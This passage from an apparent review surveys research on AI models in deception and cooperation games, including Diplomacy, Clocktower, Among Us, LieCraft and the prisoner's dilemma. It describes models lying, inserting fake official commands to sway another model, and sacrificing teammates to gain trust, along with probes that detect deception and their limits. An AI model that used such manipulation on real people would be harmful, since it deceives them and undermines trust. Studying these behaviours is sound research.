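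Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which hardly worked. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts. Of the six methods, inserting text that posed as an official command shifted the ratings most. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1 mini achieved almost nothing without the fake command.

These results don't show that lying beats reasoning in general. Mistral-Small was the only target, and the researchers say that other models might respond differently. The position also favoured some methods over others. An apology is natural after years of war, whereas reasoned arguments may be less persuasive if Turkey really is a threat. With 20 trials, a method that never succeeds could still have a true success rate of up to about 16%.

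The experiment also stopped before any lie could be found out. Turkey may win over Russia with a false promise in the spring of 1920, then lose it as an ally that autumn, once Russia has seen the orders. Success was measured only by stated attitudes, and Austria could upgrade Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and still attack it. Replaying the next set of orders as well would show whether the new attitude changed any unit's orders.

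The labels describe what the persuader was told to do, which isn't necessarily what it did. A model told to apologise sincerely may not feel any regret, and an appeal to reason can contain false claims. The gap between lying and apologising is therefore less informative than the gap between those two and the other strategies.

### Negotiation tactics in human games

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied how people negotiate when nobody assigns them a method. They labelled messages for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. One message can contain several tactics.

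Li and colleagues first needed a reliable way to label the messages. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand and agreed reasonably well, with a score of 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Small language models came closer to these expert labels than paid online workers did. The best was Qwen3-8B with both instructions and examples in its prompt. They then used it to label a large collection of human games from webDiplomacy, a site whose games were also used to train Cicero.

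All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining supply centres in the same year. Discussing moves had the highest correlation, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. Reasoning, apologies and sharing information were each about 0.18, and personal thoughts were lowest at 0.13. These correlations are weak, as even the highest accounts for only about 6% of the variation. A program that predicted from the messages whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers, even when both held the same number of centres.

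The tactics may not have caused the gains. All of them, even ones as different as apologising and discussing moves, were associated with success, perhaps partly because successful players talk more. Li and colleagues found that message length was closely related to all eight tactics and tried to control for it. Success could also lead to some of the messages. A player who betrays a neighbour in the spring has good reason to apologise in the autumn, and the captured centre then appears in the same year's results as the apology.

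The tactic labels also don't show whether a message is honest. Peskov and colleagues quote a player who wrote, "You, sir, are a terrific ally." This would count as a compliment in Li and colleagues' scheme, but the sender had marked it as a lie, and the recipient believed it.

Li and colleagues then gave language models situations from the human games and compared the models' messages with those people had written. The models used a different mix of tactics, but further training on human messages brought it closer to the human mix. This training would be useful for building agents that people find natural to negotiate with. It is less certain that it would help an agent win, because the link between tactics and success is weak.

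### A comparison from September 2026

All the Diplomacy results above come from models that are now at least a year old. A chart from September 2026 compares newer ones. In it, Claude models lied the most, and GPT-6 Astra was the strongest player without needing to lie. Only the chart is available, with no account of how its makers identified a lie, how many games they ran or what instructions they gave the models.

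"Lied the most" could mean sending the most false messages, breaking the largest share of promises, or most often contradicting a private plan in public messages. Counting false messages would make a talkative model look worse than a quiet one that lied at the same rate. The chart differs from Every's 2025 report that Claude often chose peace over victory, but the models have changed since then and the harness may have too.

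The result for GPT-6 Astra is easier to believe, because a player with good enough tactics can win without deceiving anyone. Cicero, which won mainly through its moves, broke fewer commitments than its human opponents. To find out whether Astra is honest or just had no need to lie, researchers would have to test it in losing positions where a lie would save it.

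## Hidden-role games and coordinated deception

Diplomacy allows players to lie but doesn't require it. In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly belong to an opposing team, and they can hardly win without misleading the rest. Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is the simplest well-known example. The werewolves know who their teammates are, while each villager knows only their own role. Every night the werewolves kill a villager, and every day the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to execute someone. The villagers win if they execute all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half the remaining players.

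The minority therefore has the information but can be outvoted. How often each side wins depends a lot on the number of players on each side, even if nobody says anything useful. Suppose seven players, one of them a werewolf, execute somebody at random each day. The werewolf kills a villager after each vote, so five players remain for the second vote and three for the third. It survives all three with probability 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3, or about 46%, and the villagers win the other 54% of games by luck. With two werewolves among the seven, random voting gives the villagers only 23%, so a pair of werewolves that won three games in four would not have shown that they could fool anyone.

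A werewolf can also win because the villagers reason badly, so it helps to rate models separately in each role. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* does this for seven models, with each pair playing ten matches of Werewolf. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, the site follows each game of Blood on the Clocktower with a second in which the roles stay the same but the two models swap teams, so that each model benefits once if the roles happen to favour Evil.

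### Patel's Clocktower benchmark

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The Evil team consists of a Demon and its minions, who know one another from the start. Every role has a special power, and many of the Good team's powers reveal something about the other players. That information can be wrong, because Evil players lie about it and because some of the game's rules can make it false. The Demon kills a player each night, and Good has to execute the Demon before Evil kills off the Good team.

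Patel ranked models using 386 games, in which copies of one model played the whole Good team and copies of another played the whole Evil team. Building the harness and running the games cost about $20,000, or at most $52 per ranked game. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, so it should win about 92% of games between the two.

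OpenAI's models improved especially fast. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language summary of the results, that GPT-5.4 was behind Opus 4.6 when it came out in March and that Astra is 580 points above GPT-5.4. Subtracting the ratings gives GPT-5.4 an expected win rate of about 30% against Opus 4.6.

Astra is clearly a better player than Opus 4.6, but the 92% is calculated from their ratings, and the two may have played each other only a few times. If the 386 games were spread evenly across the 45 possible pairings of ten models, each pair would have played eight or nine. Clocktower Radio gives its top two models margins of error of just over 100 points each, after 34 and 26 matches. If Patel's ratings are about as uncertain, the true gap between Astra and Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 285 to 575 points, and Astra's expected win rate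 anywhere from 84% to 96%.

Filling each team with copies of one model prevents a model from ranking higher because of a stronger teammate. It may also inflate the Evil teams' results, because copies of one model can probably follow each other's hints easily, while a team of different models might coordinate less well. It may hurt the Good team, since a bad argument that convinces one copy is likely to convince the others.

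### A Demon that turned in its own teammate

In one of the games that Patel describes, Astra played Evil against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a Good role that gets information about who might be evil. One of Harper's minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose power helps Evil whether or not the Baron is alive. Alex suggested in a private message that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

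Harper accused Alex, and the town executed Alex. The real Undertaker, a Good player who can learn an executed player's role, then announced that Alex had been the Baron. An honest player had now independently supported Harper's story. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, killed the Good players one by one, and won.

| Step | What it required of the Evil team |
|---|---|
| Alex volunteers to die | Knowing that the Baron's power would outlast him, and putting the team's victory above his own survival |
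| Harper poses as the Investigator and accuses Alex | Choosing a false role that would explain the accusation |
| The Undertaker confirms that Alex was evil | Predicting what an honest player would find out, and what the town would conclude from it |
| Harper survives to the end | Keeping the same false story consistent over several days of questions |

The accusation was true. Harper lied only about how it knew, so a player who checked whether Alex was evil would have trusted Harper more. Only an informed minority has this option, because its members know all the culprits and can give one up to gain credibility.

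Whether the town reasoned badly depends on how common such sacrifices are. Suppose that before the execution the town thinks Harper is equally likely to be an honest Investigator or a liar, and that an honest Investigator's first suspect is evil half the time. If lying Demons give up a real teammate in only 5% of games, the Undertaker's report should raise the town's confidence in Harper from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If they do it half the time, its confidence should stay at 50%. Trusting Harper was therefore sensible if the trick is rare, but players who kept encountering it should learn to discount the evidence.

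The private message also shows that the deception was planned and did not result from a later change of mind, a question that remained open in the dispute over Cicero. Alex proposed the plan before Harper carried it out, and the message explained why it would work. However, Patel chose this game because it was impressive, and one game doesn't show how often Astra plays like this. That could be checked on the benchmark's website, which according to Blanco has 538 games with the complete reasoning of every player.

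### A bargain that the Saint should have refused

In another game, Opus 5.5 played Evil and Opus 4.6 played Good. One of the Good players was the Saint, and Evil wins immediately if the Saint is executed. The Saint, again named Harper, had helped the town identify the real Demon, Jules. But one of the minions would inherit the Demon's role if Jules died, and it noted in its private reasoning that the town "wouldn't have any way to know" about the succession.

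The minion therefore joined the calls to execute Jules instead of trying to save it, but added the condition that the town execute Harper the next day if Jules's death didn't end the game. Harper was sure that Jules was the Demon and agreed, calling it a fair deal. Jules then used its last words to remind the town to hold Harper to it.

If an execution doesn't end the game, either the dead player wasn't the Demon or somebody has taken over the role. The minion's proposal left out the second possibility. Harper had identified the Demon correctly and still accepted terms under which the town would execute the Saint and lose. Clocktower players normally know which roles might be in the game, so a Good player could have raised the possibility of an heir without catching anyone in a lie. Patel says the matches also show limits in the models' long-range strategy and reasoning. Opus 4.6's acceptance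 of this bargain is a good example, although by November 2026 it was an older model.

### Whether models deceive better than they detect

In *Among us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the video game Among Us, in which a few impostors secretly kill the other members of a spaceship's crew. They used a rating called Deception Elo to measure how well models did as impostors, and reported that models were better at producing deception than at detecting it. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), this imbalance was most noticeable in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

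Deception and detection are hard to compare on one scale. Impostors' and crewmates' win rates both depend on the rules, as the example with seven villagers shows. Across a league, the two rates must also add up to 100%, so a higher win rate for impostors might mean that models are good liars, that they are poor detectives, or that the game favours impostors. Games between people under the same rules would provide a baseline. If human impostors won 50% of the time and model impostors won 70%, the difference would at least come from the players.

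Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. Llama 3.2 controlled every player. When a player found a body or called an emergency meeting, the surviving players talked for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject. The crew could win by ejecting every impostor or finishing a set of tasks, and the impostors could win by matching the crew in number.

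The impostors won considerably more often than the crew, and each additional impostor sharply reduced the crew's chances. How much the players talked made almost no difference to who won. Crews that ejected more players won more often, which Milkowski and Weninger take as a sign that talk helps only when it leads to a decision. Their interpretation is plausible, but the rules partly explain the link, because ejecting all the impostors is one of the crew's two ways to win.

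The impostors seldom told outright lies. Most of their deception was equivocation, meaning vague or hedged statements they could later explain away. They deceived more when they came under suspicion, but this did not reliably help them win. Nearly everything either side said was a directive, such as a proposal to check a particular room, and impostors offered only slightly more denials and explanations than the crew did. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training a model to be factual conflicts with the impostor's need to mislead. The model's weakness may be a simpler and sufficient explanation, since a weak model also tends to write vague statements when it can't think of a good alibi. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and the plan Alex and Harper carried out is far beyond anything in these results.

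The best available evidence on newer models suggests that they differ mainly in how well they detect deception. According to Blanco, OpenAI's advantage in the Clocktower benchmark comes from the Good role, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lie almost equally well. If so, Astra's lead over Claude comes more from being hard to fool than from fooling others, although the title of Patel's article, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, suggests the opposite. On Clocktower Radio, the top two models also win at least as often on the Good team as on the Evil team. For the reasons already given, neither result shows that models now detect deception better than they deceive, but the results make it unsafe to assume that the 2025 finding still applies to the models of late 2026.

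Detecting liars also requires not accusing innocent players. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which AI agents worked together while trying to identify saboteurs among them. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "EGG" hidden in the blank spaces of a script that GPT-5 had written. All the other agents accepted this and voted GPT-5 out. GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur.

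The unanimous vote made the case against GPT-5 look stronger than it was. Five voters who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time reach the correct majority decision 68% of the time. If four of them follow the first, the group is right only 60% of the time. A group of agents that defer to whoever sounds most certain loses the uninformed majority's main advantage. Teams made of copies of one model run a similar risk even when nobody defers, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

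Researchers can also look for deception in a model's internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, on examples in which the prompt told a model to pretend to be dishonest. The probes then detected deception in quite different settings with an AUROC consistently above 95%, even when given only the deceptive statement without the reasoning before it. An AUROC of 95% means that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive statement a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest one 95% of the time.

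A probe this good could still raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest statements. If 50 statements in 1,000 are lies, it flags 45 of them along with 95 honest ones. The researchers also found two components of the model's internal activity that tracked deception well, but changing them didn't make the model lie less. These methods also require access to the model's internals, so the other players can't use them.

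### What a lie shows when the role requires it

Every deceiver so far was assigned its role. Astra didn't choose to be the Demon, and a Demon that told the truth would be playing badly. Astra's success shows that it can deceive, but is little evidence of whether it would choose to. A model that never deceives anyone when it has a choice could play the Demon just as well, and people who enjoy bluffing at cards aren't known to be less honest at work.

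Milkowski and Weninger argue that deception in their games arises from the players' goals instead of from explicit instructions. The difference is small, because rules that give an impostor the goal of killing crewmates without getting caught leave it very little room for honesty, even if its prompt doesn't contain the word "lie".

A poor record as Evil is harder to interpret than a good one, because the model may be bad at lying or may tend to avoid lying even in a game. Its win rate as Evil is therefore a lower limit on its ability to deceive. To measure its propensity to deceive, researchers need a game in which honesty is a real option.

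### LieCraft, where players choose their side

In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players go through three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps it, or a defector, who sabotages it. Defectors learn what everyone else chose, but cooperators don't.

A mission has up to five rounds. In each, the players pass round a hand of cards and secretly play one apiece, and the cards are then revealed in shuffled order. Some cards help and others harm. An honest player may have to play a harmful card because the hand contains nothing better, so a harmful card isn't proof of guilt. Five cooperators doing their best will play three harmful cards about 9% of the time, which is as many as a lone defector needs to sabotage a full mission. After each round, the players talk and vote on whether to end the mission early. Finally, they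 nominate suspects, but only the cooperators' nominations count, and a majority of them must name the same player.

Players also earn points for playing cards that suit their side. In the example that Olson and colleagues give, the other points work out as follows when there is one defector and the sabotage conditions have been met:

| What the cooperators do | Each cooperator | The defector |
|---|---|---|
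| Accuse the defector | +5 | +2 |
| Fail to agree on a suspect | 0 | +7 |
| Accuse an innocent player | −5 | +7 |

The defector got 2 points for choosing the role and 5 more for undetected sabotage. The exact values varied between games, and all rewards doubled in the second mission and tripled in the third.

Twelve models played more than 1,000 games, with five different models in each. The game had ten versions with the same rules but different stories. One was a fantasy quest. In others, the players ran a hospital, an insurance company or an electricity grid, and defecting meant, for example, secretly putting favoured patients first or denying claims for profit. This table shows how often models chose to defect, on average across all ten stories and in three of them.

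| Model | Average | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 11% | 16% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 10% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 61% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 17% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 20% | 58% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 43% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 8% | 69% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 28% | 46% | 34% | 20% |
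| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 43% | 52% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 87% | 77% |

Each model played at least 30 games per story, so each figure for a single story is based on about 90 choices of role. Differences of 50 points are far too large to be luck, and they can't come from the payoffs, because the rules are the same in every story.

Olson and colleagues wanted realistic stories because players may suspend ordinary morality inside an obvious game. Their results fit that concern for most models, since nine of the twelve defected more often in the fantasy version than on average. Qwen2.5 was the most extreme, defecting in 88% of missions in the fantasy quest and 5% in the insurance company. It would have ranked among the most deceptive models if only the fantasy version had been tested. But both Gemma models defected less often in the fantasy version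 than on average, and Gemma 3 27B defected in 85% of finance missions and no insurance missions. Because results vary so much between stories, a model's average across the ten is a poor predictor of its behaviour in a new one.

The story that Olson and colleagues label "reversed" makes the averages even harder to interpret. Its players are criminals doing a job, and the defector is the one who goes along with undercover police. Claude defected in 26% of these missions and GPT-4o in 43%, each model's highest rate in any story. Betraying a gang to the police is arguably the ethical choice, but it counts towards the averages like any other defection. Nearly all of Claude's defections came in this story or the fantasy quest.

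### What the choice measures

Olson and colleagues set the scoring so that, by their calculation, a lone defector could expect 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator, to make up for the risk of the role. A model that only tried to maximize its score would therefore have a reason to defect. The defection rates show how often models accepted a deceptive role that the rules made attractive, and they would probably be lower if both roles had the same expected score.

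The models that defected most, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, had the lowest overall skill ratings of the twelve, at 21.8 and 21.7, while Claude had the highest, at 33.7. When the researchers multiplied all the rewards by ten, most of the open models they tested changed their choices little, which also suggests that the models weren't calculating very carefully.

Claude, the model least inclined to deceive, was also the most successful defector, winning nearly half the time in that role. This is the clearest example here of why capability and propensity need to be measured separately. However, if Claude played the minimum number of games, its success rate is based on only about 50 defections in 900 missions, almost all of them in two stories, whereas Gemini defected in about 720 missions across all ten. Also assigning every model an equal number of defector missions would make the comparison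 of skill fairer.

Across the twelve models, those that were better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. Olson and colleagues conclude that the two abilities develop together, which fits the Clocktower results, where the strongest model needed both. Training a model to catch liars could therefore also make it a better liar, but a correlation across twelve models can't establish this, since the more capable models may just be better at everything.

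*LieCraft* also states that all the models were willing to "outright lie", but in its breakdown of successful deception, ten of the twelve never succeeded with an outright falsehood. GPT-4o produced the breakdown by sorting the defectors' messages into four types, and it agreed well with human readers on 100 cases. Most models relied on influence, which means steering the group's judgement without a flat lie. Claude used influence and blame-shifting about equally, and the two Gemma models only shifted blame. Milkowski and Weninger's impostors were similarly evasive. Counting only false statements would therefore miss most of the deception in both games.

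Olson and colleagues altered some of the open models to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. The rules and payoffs were the same, so safety training had apparently made some of the models defect less. The altered models also used more direct methods, such as false statements and omissions, and were worse at winning.

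## Games in which cooperation pays

A whole game of Diplomacy is zero-sum, so two players can help each other win only at somebody else's expense. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* that cooperation among all the players therefore can't be measured, since no outcome is better for everyone than any other. Diplomacy can show whether a model looks after a useful ally, but not whether a group of models can find an arrangement that benefits all of them and keep to it. To study that, researchers need a game in which the players' total payoff can grow.

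### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest such game in common use. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, the other gets 0 | 1 point each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

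Playing repeatedly can change this, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. After each round, there is a probability δ that another round follows. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

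3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

Cheating earns a player 2 extra points once but 2 fewer in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the player expects less than one more round on average.

A milder punishment sustains cooperation only at a higher δ. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so its punishment ends once a defector cooperates again. Defecting once against it and then returning to cooperation yields 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two thirds.

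*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) traces the general result to work by Friedman in 1971 and by Fudenberg and Maskin in 1986. The result establishes only that cooperation can last. Constant defection by both players can last too, since neither gains by changing alone. If both know which round is the last, both should defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the first.

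### Evolutionary tournaments and strategic fingerprints

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used these payoffs to test whether language models respond to the chance of another round. Most of its tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that moves at random. In each of five phases, every player played a match against every other player. Between phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored badly lost them. The prompt gave each model the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after any round, and an instruction to maximise its total score.

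This table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated. The chance of another round is below the threshold of one half only in the last row, where it is 25%.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory recommends. In the 75% tournament it grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out.

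GPT-4o mini's moves in that tournament don't quite support Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of its play as a collapse into unconditional cooperation. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, the average match lasts 1.3 rounds, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything to punish. GPT-4o mini retaliated five of the six times that an opponent exploited it and the match continued. Its mistake was to cooperate in the first round, when the match would probably end immediately. Since the researchers had told it to maximise its score, this looks more like poor calculation than generosity.

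They also call a 25% chance of ending a "sweet spot" for stability, because the number of copies of each of the 12 strategies in the advanced tournament never changed. Rounding may explain this, since a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third. The population would therefore also have stayed the same if the scores were merely close. They ran each tournament only once.

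Payne and Alloui-Cros describe how a model reacts to its opponent using what they call a strategic fingerprint. A round can end in four ways: both players cooperate, only the opponent defects, only the model defects, or both defect. The fingerprint records how often the model cooperates in the round after each outcome. Suppose a model plays C, C, D, C, C, D (C for cooperate, D for defect) while its opponent plays C, D, D, C, C, C. Both cooperate in rounds 1, 4 and 5, and the model cooperates again after two of those three rounds, so its rate after mutual cooperation is 67%. Only the opponent defects in round 2, and the model defects next, so its rate after that outcome is 0%. Both defect in round 3, and the model cooperates next, which gives a rate of 100%. The model is the only defector in round 6, but no round follows, so the fingerprint has no rate for that outcome.

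In the last tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two models. The table gives the fingerprints of all three, along with those that tit-for-tat and grim trigger have by definition.

| Player | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only this player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
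| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models almost always kept cooperating once cooperation was established. After it broke down, Gemini played much like grim trigger, while Claude usually tried to cooperate again. Each model started with four copies. Claude finished with five despite its forgiveness, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

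These rates are less stable than the word "fingerprint" suggests. In the earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending but different opponents, GPT-4o mini cooperated after only 15.5% of its opponents' one-sided defections, a third of its rate here. The measure is based on only the previous round, so it does not distinguish a reliable partner's first defection from a hostile program's tenth.

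### Newer models reverse the order

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies, and they knew which round would be the last. GPT-4o mini again cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.3% of the time compared with 28.5%. The order was reversed for their successors, with Gemini 3 Flash cooperating 56.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated the most, at 71.5%.

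Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. This fits Anthropic's four larger models, which all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, but it fits poorly for OpenAI, whose models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google, whose models ranged from 8.3% to 56.8%. OpenAI's steep decline is mostly among its small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A cooperation rate therefore describes one version of a model, and researchers have to measure it again after each release. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues against treating cooperation as a stable property of a model at all, because it depends so much on the setting.

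Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave differently in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% in every round through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with a typical 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply backward induction.

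Instructions probably matter too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six models through four single-round dilemmas. Five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected nearly every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, an instruction absent from Affonso's sample prompt. Opus 4.6 had also just played nine rounds with its partner, whereas the players in a single-round game have no shared past. Giving Opus both prompts in both kinds of game would show which difference matters.

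### Welfare Diplomacy and the defector

In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues changed the scoring of Diplomacy to make an equally rich game in which everyone could gain. After each winter, a power receives one welfare point for every supply centre it controls beyond the number of its units, so a power with five centres and two units gets three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible, so nobody wins outright. The best plan for the group is to divide the unowned centres peacefully in the first year and then disband every army and fleet, but any power that disbands all its units is defenceless.

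The researchers ran ten-year games in which copies of one model played all seven powers. To measure joint welfare, they multiplied the seven players' average yearly points and took the seventh root. If any player has no points, the measure is zero, so a group can't score well by enriching six members and leaving the seventh with nothing.

GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2.0 also beat players who chose their orders at random. Mukobi and colleagues write that most of their agents achieved high welfare, but this overstates the result, since many of the models did no better than random play. The change of rules clearly affected GPT-4, whose players took far fewer centres from one another than in standard Diplomacy, so some of the models' aggression in the ordinary game is a response to its scoring.

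The researchers then introduced a defector. GPT-4 played it peacefully until the other players had only ten units between them or three years had passed. A program trained on no-press Diplomacy then took over and attacked. Once the defector held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed again and collected its points.

A single defector could profit at the others' expense. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre and built three new units. France, which had one unit left, wrote to Germany that it was glad to see their peaceful coexistence continue. Austria called Germany's aggression worrying but still disbanded its own last unit. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers played only one game with each defector or pair of defectors, but the messages leave little doubt that the other agents could be exploited.

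GPT-4 reached good results with partners that were also peaceful, but its cooperation was not robust because it did nothing to make betrayal unprofitable. Games among copies of one model can test only cooperation with willing partners, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model would do with other agents. A model's response to an opponent's defection, as recorded in its fingerprint, gives a first indication of how robust its cooperation is.

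Mukobi and colleagues also proved that peace can be stable on a simplified board, because if anyone rearms, the others retaliate by taking that player's centres. Peace is not stable if the players disarm two years before the end, since a defector can then seize centres too late for the others to respond. DeepMind's patient contract-breaker similarly exploited the other players' lack of time to respond.

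Punishment alone isn't enough either, since players make mistakes. If two grim-trigger players each defect by accident in 5% of rounds, their cooperation has a 36% chance of lasting ten rounds (0.95²⁰). In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing the random player. A version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten grew from two copies to four, while ordinary tit-for-tat stayed at two. This result is consistent with the calculation, though it comes from a single run.

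### What helps cooperation last

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation in mixed groups of models. On their scale, 0% is what the players would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| New partners each round, whose past games and past partners' games are visible | 23% |
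| New partners each round, whose own past games are visible | 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| A contract | 80% |

The mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can read in advance. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract transfers points between players depending on their actions. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rule that a lone defector gives the other player 3 points would cut the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 points to 2, less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them. DeepMind's Diplomacy programs also gained a lot from binding agreements, although other players did worse as a result.

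Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation among rational players. The gaps in the table therefore come from how the models used these mechanisms. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record, which defeats the purpose of a reputation.

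The researchers also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that scored best. In repeated games, the share of the gain rose from 59% to 99%, apparently because models that were bad at sustaining cooperation lost their users. In single-round games, it fell from 7% to 2%. Competition between models may therefore increase or reduce cooperation, depending on whether the rules reward it.

Tewolde and colleagues found that varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made little difference to cooperation with a fixed partner. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes another study in which models barely responded to this chance. The threshold in Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma is also one half, so cooperation was sustainable at every value they tried, and their result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. Payne and Alloui-Cros's design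 is more informative because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

Non-binding messages can also increase cooperation. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had pairs of small open models play ten-round games, either without communicating or after exchanging one sentence before each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the cooperation rate from 58.6% to 82.1%, and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated from 42% to 72%.

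Much of that gain arose because messages interrupted a fixed pattern of play, rather than because the models used talk to build trust. Without messages, two of the four models mostly alternated between their two options, whatever the game. Alibaba's Qwen switched every round in 91.5% of its games. It did so even in the game Harmony, where each player does better by cooperating regardless of what the other does. Messages raised Qwen's cooperation in Harmony from 50% to 94%, about as much as in the prisoner's dilemma, although players in Harmony don't need to trust each other to cooperate.

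The researchers also replayed Qwen's decisions with other texts in place of the partner's message. The real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated sentences about blue skies and green grass reduced it by 7.4. When the researchers presented the unrelated sentences as coming from the partner, switching increased. Qwen's switching therefore depended on what the message said, but also on whether there was any text at all. For the model from the Falcon family, which alternated much less, messages raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only from 70% to 80%. That increase is probably a better guide to how much messages add for a model that doesn't habitually alternate.

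### Sharing a lake

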